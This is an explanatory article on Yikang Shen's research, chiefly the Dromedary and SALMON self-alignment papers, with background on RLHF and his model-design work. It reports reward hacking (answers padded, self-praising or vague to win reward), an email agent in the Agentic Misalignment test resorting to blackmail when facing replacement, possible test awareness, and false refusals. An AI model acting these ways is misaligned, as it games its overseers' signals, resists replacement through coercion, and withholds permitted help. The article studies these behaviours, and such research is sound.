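# Yikang Shen's research on principle-driven self-alignment and easy-to-hard generalization

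## Yikang Shen's career and the problem of human supervision

Yikang Shen is a machine-learning researcher who works on language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He earned his doctorate at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and then worked at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Much of his work concerns how to build such models and train them cheaply, but four papers from 2023 and 2024 address how to get a model to behave well with very little guidance from people.

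In Dromedary, the earliest of them, a model generates its own training answers by following a short list of written rules. SALMON gives similar rules to a second model, which scores the answers. LLaVA-RLHF trains models that answer questions about images, and it also gives the scoring model extra text to judge by. "Easy-to-Hard Generalization" tests whether a scoring model trained on easy mathematics problems can improve a model's answers to harder ones, with no human supervision on the harder problems. The author lists come from dblp, an online bibliography of computer science. NeurIPS, ICLR and ACL are research conferences.

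| Short name | Title | Publication | Shen's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dromedary | Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision | NeurIPS 2023 | second of 8 authors |
| SALMON | SALMON: Self-Alignment with Instructable Reward Models | ICLR 2024 | second of 8 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF | ACL Findings 2024 | sixth of 12 |
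| Easy-to-hard | Easy-to-Hard Generalization: Scalable Alignment Beyond Human Supervision | preprint, March 2024 | third of 7 |

Zhiqing Sun, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, is listed first on all four papers. Sun led Dromedary and SALMON and shared the lead on the easy-to-hard paper with Longhui Yu. An author list does not show who had which idea, so the claims in these papers, and any views on AI alignment, belong to Shen and his co-authors together.

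### From base model to assistant

A language model is first trained to predict text. Developers collect a very large body of writing, split it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it assigns high probability to each token given the tokens before it. A model with only this training is called a base model. It has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of programming, but nothing in its training favours helpfulness. If a user types a question, it may well continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

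Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual first remedy. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and developers train the model further on those pairs. The arithmetic is the same as before, except that it now concerns the answer alone. For a prompt $x$ and a written answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training lowers the loss

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

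where $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns. The model learns to imitate the form and manner of the examples. Imitation has a limit, though: it gives no signal about which of two answers the model itself might produce is the better one.

To get that signal, developers ask people to compare answers, which is usually quicker than writing them. They then train a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number $r(x, y)$. The standard way to fit it assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer $a$ to answer $b$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

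$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,a) - r(x,b))}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores should each be preferred half the time, while a gap of 2 means that about 88% of judgements should favour the higher-scoring answer. Training adjusts the reward model until these predicted chances match the recorded choices as well as possible.

In the last stage the SFT model becomes the policy, the model that generates answers and keeps learning. It produces answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In full, training tries to maximise

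$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{SFT}}).$$

The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Developers include this term because a reward model only approximates human judgement and is accurate mainly on answers like those in its training data. Without some restraint, the policy tends to find answers that score well for bad reasons. For instance, if the people who made the comparisons tended to prefer longer answers, the policy can raise its score by padding. Researchers call this reward hacking, and the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers can also use a reward model without reinforcement learning, by sampling many answers from a model and keeping the one with the highest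 score.

### What human labels cost, and where they fail

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 described in 2022, shows the labour involved. About 40 contractors labelled the data. The supervised stage used roughly 13,000 prompts, and the reward model used roughly 33,000 more. For each prompt in the second set, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers (ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs). Even so, contractors who compared the same answers agreed only about 73% of the time, so a reward model trained on such data picks up a fair amount of noise.

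The expense also recurs, because as the policy improves, its answers drift away from those in the original comparisons, and the reward model becomes less reliable on them unless someone collects new judgements. A developer who changes their mind about what a good answer looks like has the same problem, since the old preferences are encoded in the reward model's weights and can't be edited like a document. Many open projects in 2023 avoided the cost by training on answers from ChatGPT. This approach still relied on human labelling that OpenAI had paid for, so it shows little about how far developers can do without such labelling.

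Money would solve most of this, but not the case where the labeller cannot tell which answer is right. Almost anyone can choose between two soup recipes, but choosing between two long proofs, one of which has a gap, takes a mathematician and perhaps an afternoon. For some work, there may be no qualified judge. Labellers who cannot tell which answer is better still pick one, and they are likely to reward a confident tone or a tidy layout. RLHF then trains the policy to produce more of what they reward. The problem of supervising AI systems on work that people cannot reliably judge is called scalable oversight.

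Shen and co-authors worked on both difficulties. Dromedary and SALMON are mainly attempts to reduce the number of human labels, while the easy-to-hard paper addresses tasks too hard for the supervisor. The two goals are worth separating when reading the results, because a written rule such as "the answer should be accurate" replaces thousands of labels only if the model applying it can recognise an inaccurate answer, and it may not be able to on hard questions.

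### A doctorate on the structure of sentences

Shen studied at Beihang University in Beijing from 2009 to 2016, for a bachelor's and then a master's degree, according to *Authors on topic*, a web page on the careers of researchers who work on certain efficient model designs. His first papers as lead author, from 2015, were about matching questions to answers on community question-and-answer sites. The same page dates his doctorate at the University of Montreal to 2016–2021. A biography from those years on Underline, a site that hosts conference talks, describes his research into how deep learning can capture the hidden structure of language. It lists systematic generalization, roughly the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts, as one goal. It also mentions internships at Microsoft Research and Google AI.

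Sentences contain phrases nested inside other phrases. In "the keys that the man in the hat dropped are mine", the verb "are" belongs with "keys", eight words earlier, and the words between them form a nested clause. A standard recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and carries a memory vector forward, has no built-in mechanism for representing this nesting. Shen's best-known paper of the period, "Ordered Neurons", which won a best paper award at ICLR in 2019, adds one by ranking the units of the memory vector. Two extra gates, computed as running totals of probabilities so that their values can only rise or only fall along the ranking, ensure that when the network overwrites a unit, it also overwrites all the units below it. High-ranking units therefore tend to hold information that lasts for a long phrase or a whole sentence, while low-ranking ones change with every small phrase,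 and a researcher can infer an approximate parse tree from where the memory resets.

Ordered Neurons learned that tree from plain text, recovering part of the grammatical structure that linguists had spent years annotating by hand. Shen, whom Mila lists among its alumni, and his co-authors later did something similar in "StructFormer" (2021) with a transformer, the design behind current language models. According to the abstract, the model induces both a tree of phrases and a graph of which word depends on which as it learns to fill in missing words. Human labels still helped, however. In a 2020 paper by Wenyu Du, with Shen as third author, models that received hand-made parse trees as an extra training signal predicted text better and produced better trees. Shen was therefore working on how much structure a model can find for itself, and how much people must point out, several years before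 he turned to assistants. The connection is thematic, as the alignment papers do not use the parsing methods.

### Efficient open models at IBM

*Authors on topic* dates Shen's years at IBM to 2022–2025. The work there that bears his name most prominently concerns the sparse mixture of experts, a way of making a model larger without making it proportionally slower. An ordinary transformer applies all its weights to every token. A sparse mixture replaces some of its layers with a set of parallel sub-networks, the experts, plus a small router. For each token $x$ the router scores the experts, selects the few with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs:

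$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top-}k(x)} g_i(x)\, E_i(x),$$

where $E_i$ is an expert and $g_i$ the weight that the router gives it. The remaining experts do no computation for that token. One therefore has to quote two sizes for such a model: the total number of parameters, which determines how much memory it needs, and the active number, which determines most of the computing per token.

JetMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that Shen described in a 2024 paper with Zhen Guo, Tianle Cai and Zengyi Qin, has about 8 billion parameters, of which about 2 billion are active. Each mixture layer has eight experts and uses two of them per token. JetMoE has experts both in its attention layers, which relate each token to the others, and in the layers that follow them, whereas most earlier mixture-of-experts models had them only in the latter. The paper's subtitle, "Reaching Llama2 Performance with 0.1M Dollars",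 refers to the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's open Llama 2. Training took about 30,000 hours on Nvidia H100 processors and cost less than 100,000 dollars, or at most about 3.30 dollars an hour. That can cover little beyond rented computing, and it leaves out salaries and failed attempts. It was still a very low price for a model of that quality in early 2024.

Shen worked on several related projects before JetMoE. He was second author of a 2022 paper on choosing attention heads for each token, and first author of ModuleFormer, a modular language model, in 2023. He was also second author of ScatterMoE, software that runs mixtures of experts on graphics processors without padding the data or copying it unnecessarily. Shawn Tan, the first author, and colleagues measured higher throughput and lower memory use than with Megablocks, an existing library.

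Shen also contributed to Granite, IBM's family of open models. He is fourth of 46 authors on the paper that introduced the Granite Code models, which range from 3 to 34 billion parameters and handle 116 programming languages. He is tenth on a follow-up paper that extended the context length of some of these models (the amount of text they can take in at once) to 128,000 tokens. Author lists this long reflect a company effort and do not show which parts were Shen's.

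His later work returns to the design of attention, and to something close to the old interest in structure. A transformer needs to know the order of its tokens, and most current models supply it through rotary position encoding, which rotates the vectors for two tokens by an angle that depends only on the distance between them. What stands between the two tokens makes no difference to the rotation. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *PaTH Attention*, replaced the fixed rotation with a product of matrices, one for each intervening token, of the form

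$$H_t = I - \beta_t w_t w_t^{\top},$$

where the model computes the vector $w_t$ and the number $\beta_t$ from the input at that position. The effect of one token on another can now depend on the path between them. This matters for state tracking, such as following a ball through a series of swaps between cups, which ordinary transformers find difficult. The authors proved that a single layer of the new kind can solve a problem that, on a standard assumption in complexity theory, lies beyond ordinary transformers with any fixed number of layers. In language-modelling tests with 760 million parameters their design also did better than rotary encoding. That is a small model by current standards, and the result leaves open how much of the gain would survive at full scale.

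The May 2025 version of *PaTH Attention* lists affiliations with MIT, the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, Stanford and Microsoft. Only the MIT-IBM lab fits Shen's record, so it is his last well-documented affiliation. *Authors on topic* lists him at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, from 2025 onwards, but gives no source. SpaceX has since bought xAI, and Wayt, in *The SpaceXAI Exodus*, counted more than 50 departures after the purchase among the researchers and engineers on its Grok models. A move to xAI in 2025 is plausible, but it would not establish where Shen works now.

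## Dromedary: training a model on its own principle-guided answers

In *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) tried to train an assistant, Dromedary, without using answers from ChatGPT or a similar OpenAI model. Their procedure, Self-Align, started from LLaMA-65b, a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta, and had it write both the questions and the answers for its own training. People supplied 195 sample prompts, 16 principles and 5 in-context exemplars.

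### The four stages

The first stage produces prompts. Self-Instruct, an existing method, gives a model some sample tasks, has it write new ones, discards the poor or repetitive ones and adds the rest to the pool of samples. It produced 267,597 prompts from 175 hand-written ones. The authors also wanted questions that a language model cannot answer or is likely to get wrong, so they listed 20 types, such as those that need real-time information, legal expertise or knowledge of future events. LLaMA proposed topics for each type and then wrote questions from samples of topics and types. This added 99,121 prompts, for a total of about 367,000.

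In the second stage, the model answers these prompts. Each prompt follows the 16 principles and then the five exemplars. Some principles tell the assistant how to behave, such as steering users away from illegal or harmful topics and admitting when it doesn't know something. Others describe what it can do, such as write poems, stories and code (principle 15). In the exemplars, the assistant names the relevant principles in a passage of "internal thoughts" before it answers. The principles and exemplars took up around 1,800 tokens, nearly all of LLaMA's context window, so the authors capped each new output at 256 tokens. After removing low-quality answers, they had 258,878 prompt-answer pairs, covering about 71% of the prompts.

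The third stage, "principle engraving", is supervised fine-tuning on those pairs with the principles, exemplars and thoughts removed. Write $c$ for the long document, $x$ for a prompt and $\pi_0$ for the base model. The second stage samples thoughts $z$ and an answer $y$,

$$(z, y) \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid c, x),$$

and the third trains a model $\pi$ to lower $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$. The answer was written with $c$ in view, but the new model has to produce it from $x$ and a short introduction giving its name and purpose. Training therefore pushes the influence of $c$ into the weights. The authors adjusted only a small set of added weights in the attention layers, in a single pass over the data.

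The third-stage model's answers were often too brief, and it sometimes recited Wikipedia without addressing the question. In the fourth stage, the authors prompted it for extensive, detailed answers, collected 358,777 of them, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model, LLaMA-65b, on these answers to produce the final Dromedary.

### One question, from rules to training pair

The paper's main example is the question "who is the president of the US in 2025?" In its internal thoughts, the model writes that the question is about 2025 but its knowledge ends in 2021, and it cites rules 3 (helpful), 7 (candor) and 12 (dated knowledge). It then declines to predict the president, names Joe Biden as the president in 2021 and tells the user to check a current source. A training pair made from this would contain the question and the answer, without the rules or the reasoning.

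This question is one of the five exemplars, which people wrote in full for LLaMA to imitate. The model followed it closely. When one of the generated prompts asked for the characters in the 2023 season of *Stranger Things*, the model classed this as a future event, invoked rule 12, and gave nearly the same reply as the exemplar, including the words "my knowledge only goes up until September 2021". The authors picked this case by hand as an illustration, but it shows the kind of answer used in the third stage.

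The final model did not always follow its exemplars. In two others, the assistant is asked about the weather and about Zhiqing Sun, and it admits that it lacks the information. Yet Sun and colleagues list similar questions among the final model's failures. It answered "What is the weather like in New York today?" with the city's population and area, and "Who is Zhiqing Sun?" with an invented biography of a professor born in 1966. Failures on questions this close to the exemplars support the authors' caution against treating the principles as firm guarantees.

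### Rules before the answer or after it

Anthropic had already used written principles to train a model in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). That work also used 16 principles, but applied them to answers the model had already written. The model first answered a prompt designed to elicit a harmful answer, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. It then criticised and rewrote its answer four times, each time under a randomly chosen principle. The researchers fine-tuned a base model on the rewritten answers. In a second phase, a model compared pairs of answers under the principles, and these judgements helped to train a reward model for reinforcement learning.

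Self-Align gives the model all its rules before it answers, and the model selects the ones that apply. This takes one pass, while the critique and revision in Constitutional AI take several, but the whole list must fit in the prompt. Constitutional AI needs only one principle at a time, so its list can be any length. Critique also works on the actual answer, so it can catch a mistake that the question gave no reason to expect.

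Sun and colleagues also argue that self-critique requires a model that has already been through RLHF, whereas their method starts from a base model. Anthropic did use an RLHF model in 2022, but the claim is too strong as a general requirement, because Bai and colleagues describe the starting point as any model trained to follow instructions. Dromedary still needed much less human labour, since Anthropic set out to replace only the labels for harm and kept 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

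### Results in 2023

Dromedary scored 69% on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false claims. This was the best result at the time, ahead of GPT-4. But the researchers used a modified ranking method, in which they asked the model whether each candidate answer was true or false and compared the probabilities. They took GPT-4's score from OpenAI's report, so Dromedary's lead may be partly due to the scoring method.

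The other results can be used to compare the base model with the two versions of Dromedary. In HHH Eval, a model picks the better of two answers on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. In the written version of TruthfulQA, trained models score answers on whether they are truthful and whether they are informative.

| Test | LLaMA-65b | Dromedary, third stage | Dromedary, final | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
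| HHH Eval, overall | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.87 (ChatGPT) |
| HHH Eval, harmless | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.95 (ChatGPT) |
| HHH Eval, honest | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.80 (ChatGPT) |
| TruthfulQA, truthful | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.84 (Vicuna) |
| TruthfulQA, truthful and informative | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.84 (Vicuna) |

Nearly all of the improvement on HHH Eval was in harmlessness. Each category has only about 50 comparisons, so the change in honesty amounts to one comparison. On TruthfulQA, the share of truthful answers rose by 15 points, but about half of that increase came from answers that were truthful but uninformative, such as a refusal to commit. Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT conversations, did much better with only 13 billion parameters.

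The authors also had GPT-4 rate chatbots' answers to the Vicuna project's test questions. Dromedary beat Alpaca and OpenAI's Text-Davinci-003 but lost to ChatGPT and Vicuna. It did relatively well on questions that needed reasoning and worse on writing, role-play and general knowledge, where a good answer depends more on organisation.

The fourth stage improved the written answers but slightly lowered scores on several multiple-choice tests. The authors called this loss the "verbose tax", after "alignment tax", an existing term for abilities a model loses in alignment training. They did not find its cause. On HHH Eval the loss was about four questions out of 200, so its size is very uncertain. It may also have been avoidable, because Dromedary-2, a successor built on Llama 2 with better exemplars, did well without the fourth stage.

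### How much human help was left out of the count?

The paper's main claim is that the whole process needed fewer than 300 lines of human annotation, compared with 77,000 annotations for InstructGPT. The 195 prompts, 16 principles and 5 exemplars fit within that limit. But the two counts are hardly comparable, because writing a principle that shapes a quarter of a million answers takes more thought than assigning one preference label, and the line count excludes any time spent trying different wordings.

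The advertised number of lines also leaves out some data. In the third stage, the authors added 910 question-and-answer pairs, modified from "dummy" data in the Vicuna project, to teach the model its own identity. These pairs make up less than half a percent of the training set and probably had little effect on the benchmark scores, but there are three times as many of them as advertised lines. For the comparison judged by GPT-4, Dromedary's prompt also included two worked conversations, one taken from Vicuna.

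Dromedary also borrows from ChatGPT, though less obviously. The exemplars open with "As an AI language model" and give September 2021 as the limit of the model's knowledge. Both were familiar features of ChatGPT, and the date did not fit LLaMA, whose training text included Wikipedia pages from 2022. The researchers also drew on Constitutional AI and Microsoft's Bing chatbot when they wrote the principles. "From scratch" is fair in the narrow sense that most of the training answers did not come from an assistant trained with RLHF, which sets Dromedary apart from Alpaca and Vicuna. But the researchers had such assistants as examples when they decided what a good answer should sound like.

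Two missing experiments matter more than the exact count. The researchers did not run a formal human evaluation of Dromedary's answers, leaving that for future work. GPT-4 is a reasonable substitute for human judges for some purposes. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that it agreed with crowd workers on 78% of comparisons, while the workers agreed with each other on 82%, but that test used only 50 examples from other models. The Dromedary researchers also did not test the effect of removing principles, so the results cannot separate the effect of the 16 rules from that of the five exemplars. It is quite possible that the exemplars account for most of the effect. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues found that the number of principles made no significant difference to harmlessness scores.

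### Does this kind of training change more than style?

Zhou and colleagues proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities from predicting text, and that alignment only teaches it which format to use with users. They fine-tuned the same LLaMA-65b on 1,000 carefully chosen examples to produce LIMA. People judged LIMA's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as Text-Davinci-003's in 65%. They group Dromedary with methods that favour quantity over quality. If 1,000 good examples are enough to teach a model its tone, a quarter of a million synthetic ones seem a roundabout way to do it.

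A second experiment dropped the training. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) took answers from the chat version of Llama 2 and checked, at each token, what the base version would have chosen given the same preceding text. The two agreed on 77.7% of tokens. The tokens where they differed most were largely stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and the openings of safety warnings. The researchers then gave base models a system prompt and three exemplars, which is close to Dromedary's second stage without the third. Prompted this way, the base Mistral-7b scored 4.63 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for Mistral's own fine-tuned version. The weaker Llama-2-7b scored lower than its fine-tuned version.

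Some of Dromedary's answers fit the objection well. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, Dromedary replied that as an AI language model it could not answer, and recommended a library or an internet search. This reply copies the layout of the weather exemplar. Rule 4 requires the assistant to check whether a question is valid, but Dromedary did not point out that there is no need to eat socks.

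However, the token counts understate the effect of alignment training, because changing a few tokens can change a model's behaviour greatly. Lin and colleagues let the base model continue an answer that the chat model had begun. Once a reply opens with "I cannot", most of the following words are easy to predict, but those first words determine whether the user gets help with a burglary. Lin and colleagues also accept that training may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents, and *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) points out that such experiments show superficial methods working only "to a certain degree".

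More recent work makes the dispute measurable. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, ask how much information one must add to a model before it performs a task well. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\},$$

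the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target when it can use the model. Nobody can compute this exactly, so they search for short programs and treat their lengths as upper bounds. A program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance on some tasks. But a model fresh from text prediction could need megabytes or even gigabytes to reach its best results, and further training cut that by several orders of magnitude. On this account the ability is mostly there beforehand, as the hypothesis holds, and later training does substantial work in making it easy to reach.

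The objection seems largely right about Dromedary's knowledge but too strong about its behavior. The honesty score barely changed, which fits the objection. But the harmlessness score rose from 0.71 to 0.91, and that improvement is useful even if the model learned no new facts.

### Written rules in later training

In Self-Align's central step, a model answers with the rules in its prompt and then trains on the answers without the rules. This step has since become part of mainstream safety training. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes its use on OpenAI's o-series reasoning models. OpenAI puts the relevant safety policy in the prompt, has a model reason about it and answer, deletes the policy, and fine-tunes on what remains. It then applies reinforcement learning with a reward model that has access to the policies. The similarity does not prove that Self-Align influenced OpenAI, which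 presents its method mainly as a departure from RLHF and Constitutional AI.

OpenAI's method differs from Dromedary's mainly in keeping the reasoning in the training data. The model learns to recall the policy and think it through before answering, whereas Dromedary learned only the answers. OpenAI argues that methods which use a specification only to produce training labels lose the specification itself, and this criticism also applies to principle engraving. OpenAI reported that o1 did much better than GPT-4o on its safety tests. However, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, found that models trained this way can retain unsafe behaviour from their base model.

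Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, cite Self-Align and leave even more of the work to the model. They started with Qwen 3.6-27B, a reasoning model already trained as an assistant, and a written specification of good behaviour adapted largely from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. From a short list of domains and threats, the model wrote 14,274 prompts in matched pairs. The two prompts in a pair differ in one decisive fact, such as whether an agent has permission to act. The model also wrote a marking scheme for each prompt, checked the tasks against the specification, and rejected any it found too easy. It then generated 16 answers per prompt with the specification in view. The researchers kept the best answer that the model judged fully compliant and trained on it with its reasoning included.

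All the training data were single exchanges, but the tests mostly used the model as an agent. On AgentHarm, which measures how far a model carries out harmful requests with tools, the score fell from 22.6 to 14.8 with no loss on harmless tasks. On Agentic Misalignment, where an email agent facing replacement can resort to blackmail or worse, the rate of misconduct fell from 79.1% to 3.8%. A version of deliberative alignment that used simpler self-written prompts had a rate of 11.6%, which suggests that the quality of the prompts matters. General ability declined modestly, with accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, dropping from 85.2% to 82.0%.

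Zhang and colleagues also ran the kind of test that Dromedary lacked. When they cut the specification down to the titles of its principles, misconduct fell less than with the full version, so the explanations accounted for some of the reduction. A specification that covered only safety reduced misconduct the most but made the model worse at harmless tasks. Switching off the trained model's reasoning at test time raised its misconduct rate from 3.8% to 38.4%. This is evidence against Dromedary's choice to discard the thoughts, at least for models that can reason well.

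SIGMA does not show whether a model can align itself from scratch, because it started with a model that Qwen's developers had already trained as an assistant. The same model writes the tasks and judges the answers, so training can reinforce its misreadings of the specification along with its good judgement. The researchers also acknowledge that models may recognise alignment tests, in which case a rate of 3.8% in testing could understate the rate in real use.

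## SALMON and LLaVA-RLHF: reward models that are given text to judge by

Self-Align trains a model to copy answers written under principles, but gives it no signal about which of its own answers follow the principles best. In *SALMON* (2023), Sun, Shen and colleagues supplied that signal by giving the principles to the reward model.

SALMON's reward model, which the paper calls "instructable", takes written principles as input, so developers can try to change what it rewards by editing a few sentences. Constitutional AI's reward model learned from choices made under principles, but did not take the principles as input.

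### Training a reward model to read principles

The process starts with a model that has already been through Self-Align. It writes two answers to each of about 9,800 prompts and then compares them under ten principles, one at a time. Each comparison ends in a choice between (A) and (B), and the researchers record the probability that the model assigns to each letter. Models can favour one position whatever the content, so the researchers repeat the comparison with the answers swapped. The score for a principle is

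$$s = \frac{1}{2}\left[\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} + \log\frac{P'(B)}{P'(A)}\right],$$

where $P$ gives the probabilities in the original order and $P'$ those after the swap. A positive score favours the answer that came first originally. Suppose the model picks that answer with probability 0.7 in the first position but only 0.4 in the second. The two terms are 0.85 and −0.41, and their average is 0.22, a weak preference.

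To turn these scores into training data, the researchers draw a random subset of the principles for each pair and reverse some of them. The reversed ethics rule, for instance, tells the AI to avoid content that is free from offensive material. The principle with the largest gap between the two answers then decides which answer counts as better. The paper works through a case with three principles, with the ethics rule reversed:

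| Principle | Answer A | Answer B | A's lead | A's lead after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 2 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Ethical (reversed) | 3 | 5 | −2 | +2 |
| Specific | 6 | 5 | +1 | +1 |

Answer A wins because of its two-point lead under the reversed ethics rule. Without the reversal, B would have won on ethics alone, despite being worse on the other two counts. Such reversals keep the reward model from favouring answers that are merely good in general, since the same answer can win or lose depending on the text the model is given. However, the label reflects only one principle, so the reward model learns little about weighing several small advantages against one large fault, even though, according to its prompt, a good response should meet all the criteria.

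The reward model then learns from the labelled pairs by lowering the Bradley-Terry loss, which is the standard preference formula with the principles added:

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, p, y^+) - r_\theta(x, p, y^-)\big)\right].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the reward model's weights, $x$ for the prompt, $p$ for the text of the chosen principles, and $y^+$ and $y^-$ for the better and worse answers under $p$. The score is $r_\theta$, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the training pairs, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$.

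For reinforcement learning, the researchers use a second list of 14 principles and draw three at random for each prompt. They draw the rule on consistent reasoning more often for reasoning problems, and the ethics rule more often for prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The policy $\pi$ learns to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r_\theta(x, p, y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

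where $y$ is an answer sampled from $\pi$, $\pi_0$ is the policy before this stage, and the penalty weight $\beta$ is 0.02. The policy receives only $x$. It has no access to the three principles behind its score, so it does best by meeting all those that are likely to apply.

### Reward hacking and the rules written against it

In early runs, the policy hacked its reward in three ways: it gave general advice instead of a concrete solution, ended answers by praising them, and taught too much, for example by adding a similar worked problem after solving the user's.

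Anthropic and Meta had countered such habits by collecting new human comparisons about once a week. Sun and colleagues instead wrote an extra rule for each habit, such as that the AI should avoid commenting on its own response. They added these rules to the reward model's prompt without changing its weights.

They also tested the rule against self-praise directly. They took human comparisons from Anthropic and tried to mislead the judge by inserting a sentence that called the response helpful, natural, accurate and safe. The figures below are the percentage of pairs on which each judge agreed with the human choice.

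| Judge | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Helpfulness, with self-praise inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Align model, asked which answer is more helpful | 68.4 | 44.2 | 20.0 |
| Self-Align model, asked which answer is more harmless | 67.2 | 54.3 | 19.1 |
| Reward model before training on principles | 71.8 | 70.3 | 56.3 |
| Instructable reward model, helpfulness rules | 72.1 | 64.1 | 17.3 |
| Instructable reward model, harmlessness rules | 59.2 | 71.2 | 15.0 |
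| Instructable reward model, rules against hacking | 69.8 | 66.9 | 89.8 |

With the helpfulness rules, self-praise cut the reward model's accuracy from 72.1% to 17.3%, far below chance. The rules against hacking raised it to 89.8% but lowered accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons by about two points. This is good evidence that the reward model responds to its instructions, although the test was favourable because the researchers had written a rule specifically against self-praise.

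In the same table, the reward model scored 56.3% on this test before its training on principles, while the Self-Align model, whose judgements supplied the labels for that training, scored only about 20%. The reward model probably learned its preference for self-praise from those labels. If so, the written rule corrected a bias that self-labelling had introduced.

### Dromedary-2's results

Sun and colleagues built the assistant Dromedary-2 by applying Self-Align and then SALMON to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. They mainly compared it with Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had made from the same base model with conventional RLHF. MT-Bench is a set of two-part questions, and GPT-4 scores the answers out of 10. AlpacaEval measures how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answers to those of Text-Davinci-003.

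| Test | Dromedary-2 before reinforcement learning | Dromedary-2 after | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 6.91 | 7.37 | 6.88 |
| AlpacaEval | not reported | 88.3% | 92.7% |
| TruthfulQA, truthful | 0.89 | 0.98 | not reported |
| TruthfulQA, truthful and informative | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| HumanEval (programming) | not reported | 40.6 | 35.0 |

Dromedary-2 already matched Llama 2 Chat on MT-Bench before SALMON was applied, so SALMON's contribution is the 0.46 points it gained afterward. ChatGPT scored 7.94 on the same benchmark. Llama 2 Chat scored higher than Dromedary-2 on AlpacaEval, so the paper's claim that Dromedary-2 "significantly surpasses" it is too broad.

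GPT-4 was the judge in both chatbot tests, and the researchers left human evaluation to later work. This matters because they also rewarded length, on the grounds that users and AI judges tend to prefer longer answers. For general questions, they added a bonus of five times the answer's length in tokens divided by 1,024. A 600-token answer therefore gained about one point over a 400-token answer, a gap that corresponds to a 73% preference on the Bradley-Terry scale. Without a run that omits the bonus, it is impossible to tell how much of the 0.46 came from better answers and how much from longer ones.

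Length is less likely to explain any gains in reasoning, because the researchers penalized it on reasoning questions. In one example they picked by hand, the model had to find the remainder when a number is divided by 4. Before reinforcement learning it answered 8, which is too large to be a remainder. Afterwards it correctly answered 0.

The truthfulness result looks strong, but about one answer in seven was truthful without being informative. The figure for Llama 2 Chat comes from Meta's report, which may have used a different automatic judge. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that Dromedary-2 still invented information and made reasoning errors in practice.

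There is much less evidence on false refusals, where an assistant declines a harmless request. The researchers removed the safety principles and trained Llama 2 Chat with SALMON for 100 steps. Its MT-Bench score rose from 6.88 to 6.95, but they reported no refusal rate, even though the paper describes the method as proven to reduce false refusals. A separate attempt to steer the base model towards helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness changed the matching HHH Eval score by only two or three points, which is one or two questions in each category.

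### What "zero preference annotations" leaves out

The SALMON paper lists 6 human demonstrations and 0 human preference annotations for Dromedary-2, compared with 27,540 and 1,418,091 for Llama 2 Chat. But the researchers trained the reward model on 160,000 human preferences from Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset and another 160,000 from Stanford's SHP before giving it any principles. Stanford derived the SHP preferences from Reddit users' votes, though the researchers call them synthetic.

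The human data seems to have mattered most for harmlessness. The Self-Align model agreed with people on at most 54.3% of the harmlessness comparisons, little better than guessing. The reward model reached 70.3% after training on the human data alone, and training on principles raised that only to 71.2%. The test comparisons came from the same Anthropic project as half of the training data, which probably helped. On helpfulness, the human data added about three points. Sun and colleagues did not train a version without it, so nobody knows how well SALMON works on self-generated preferences alone.

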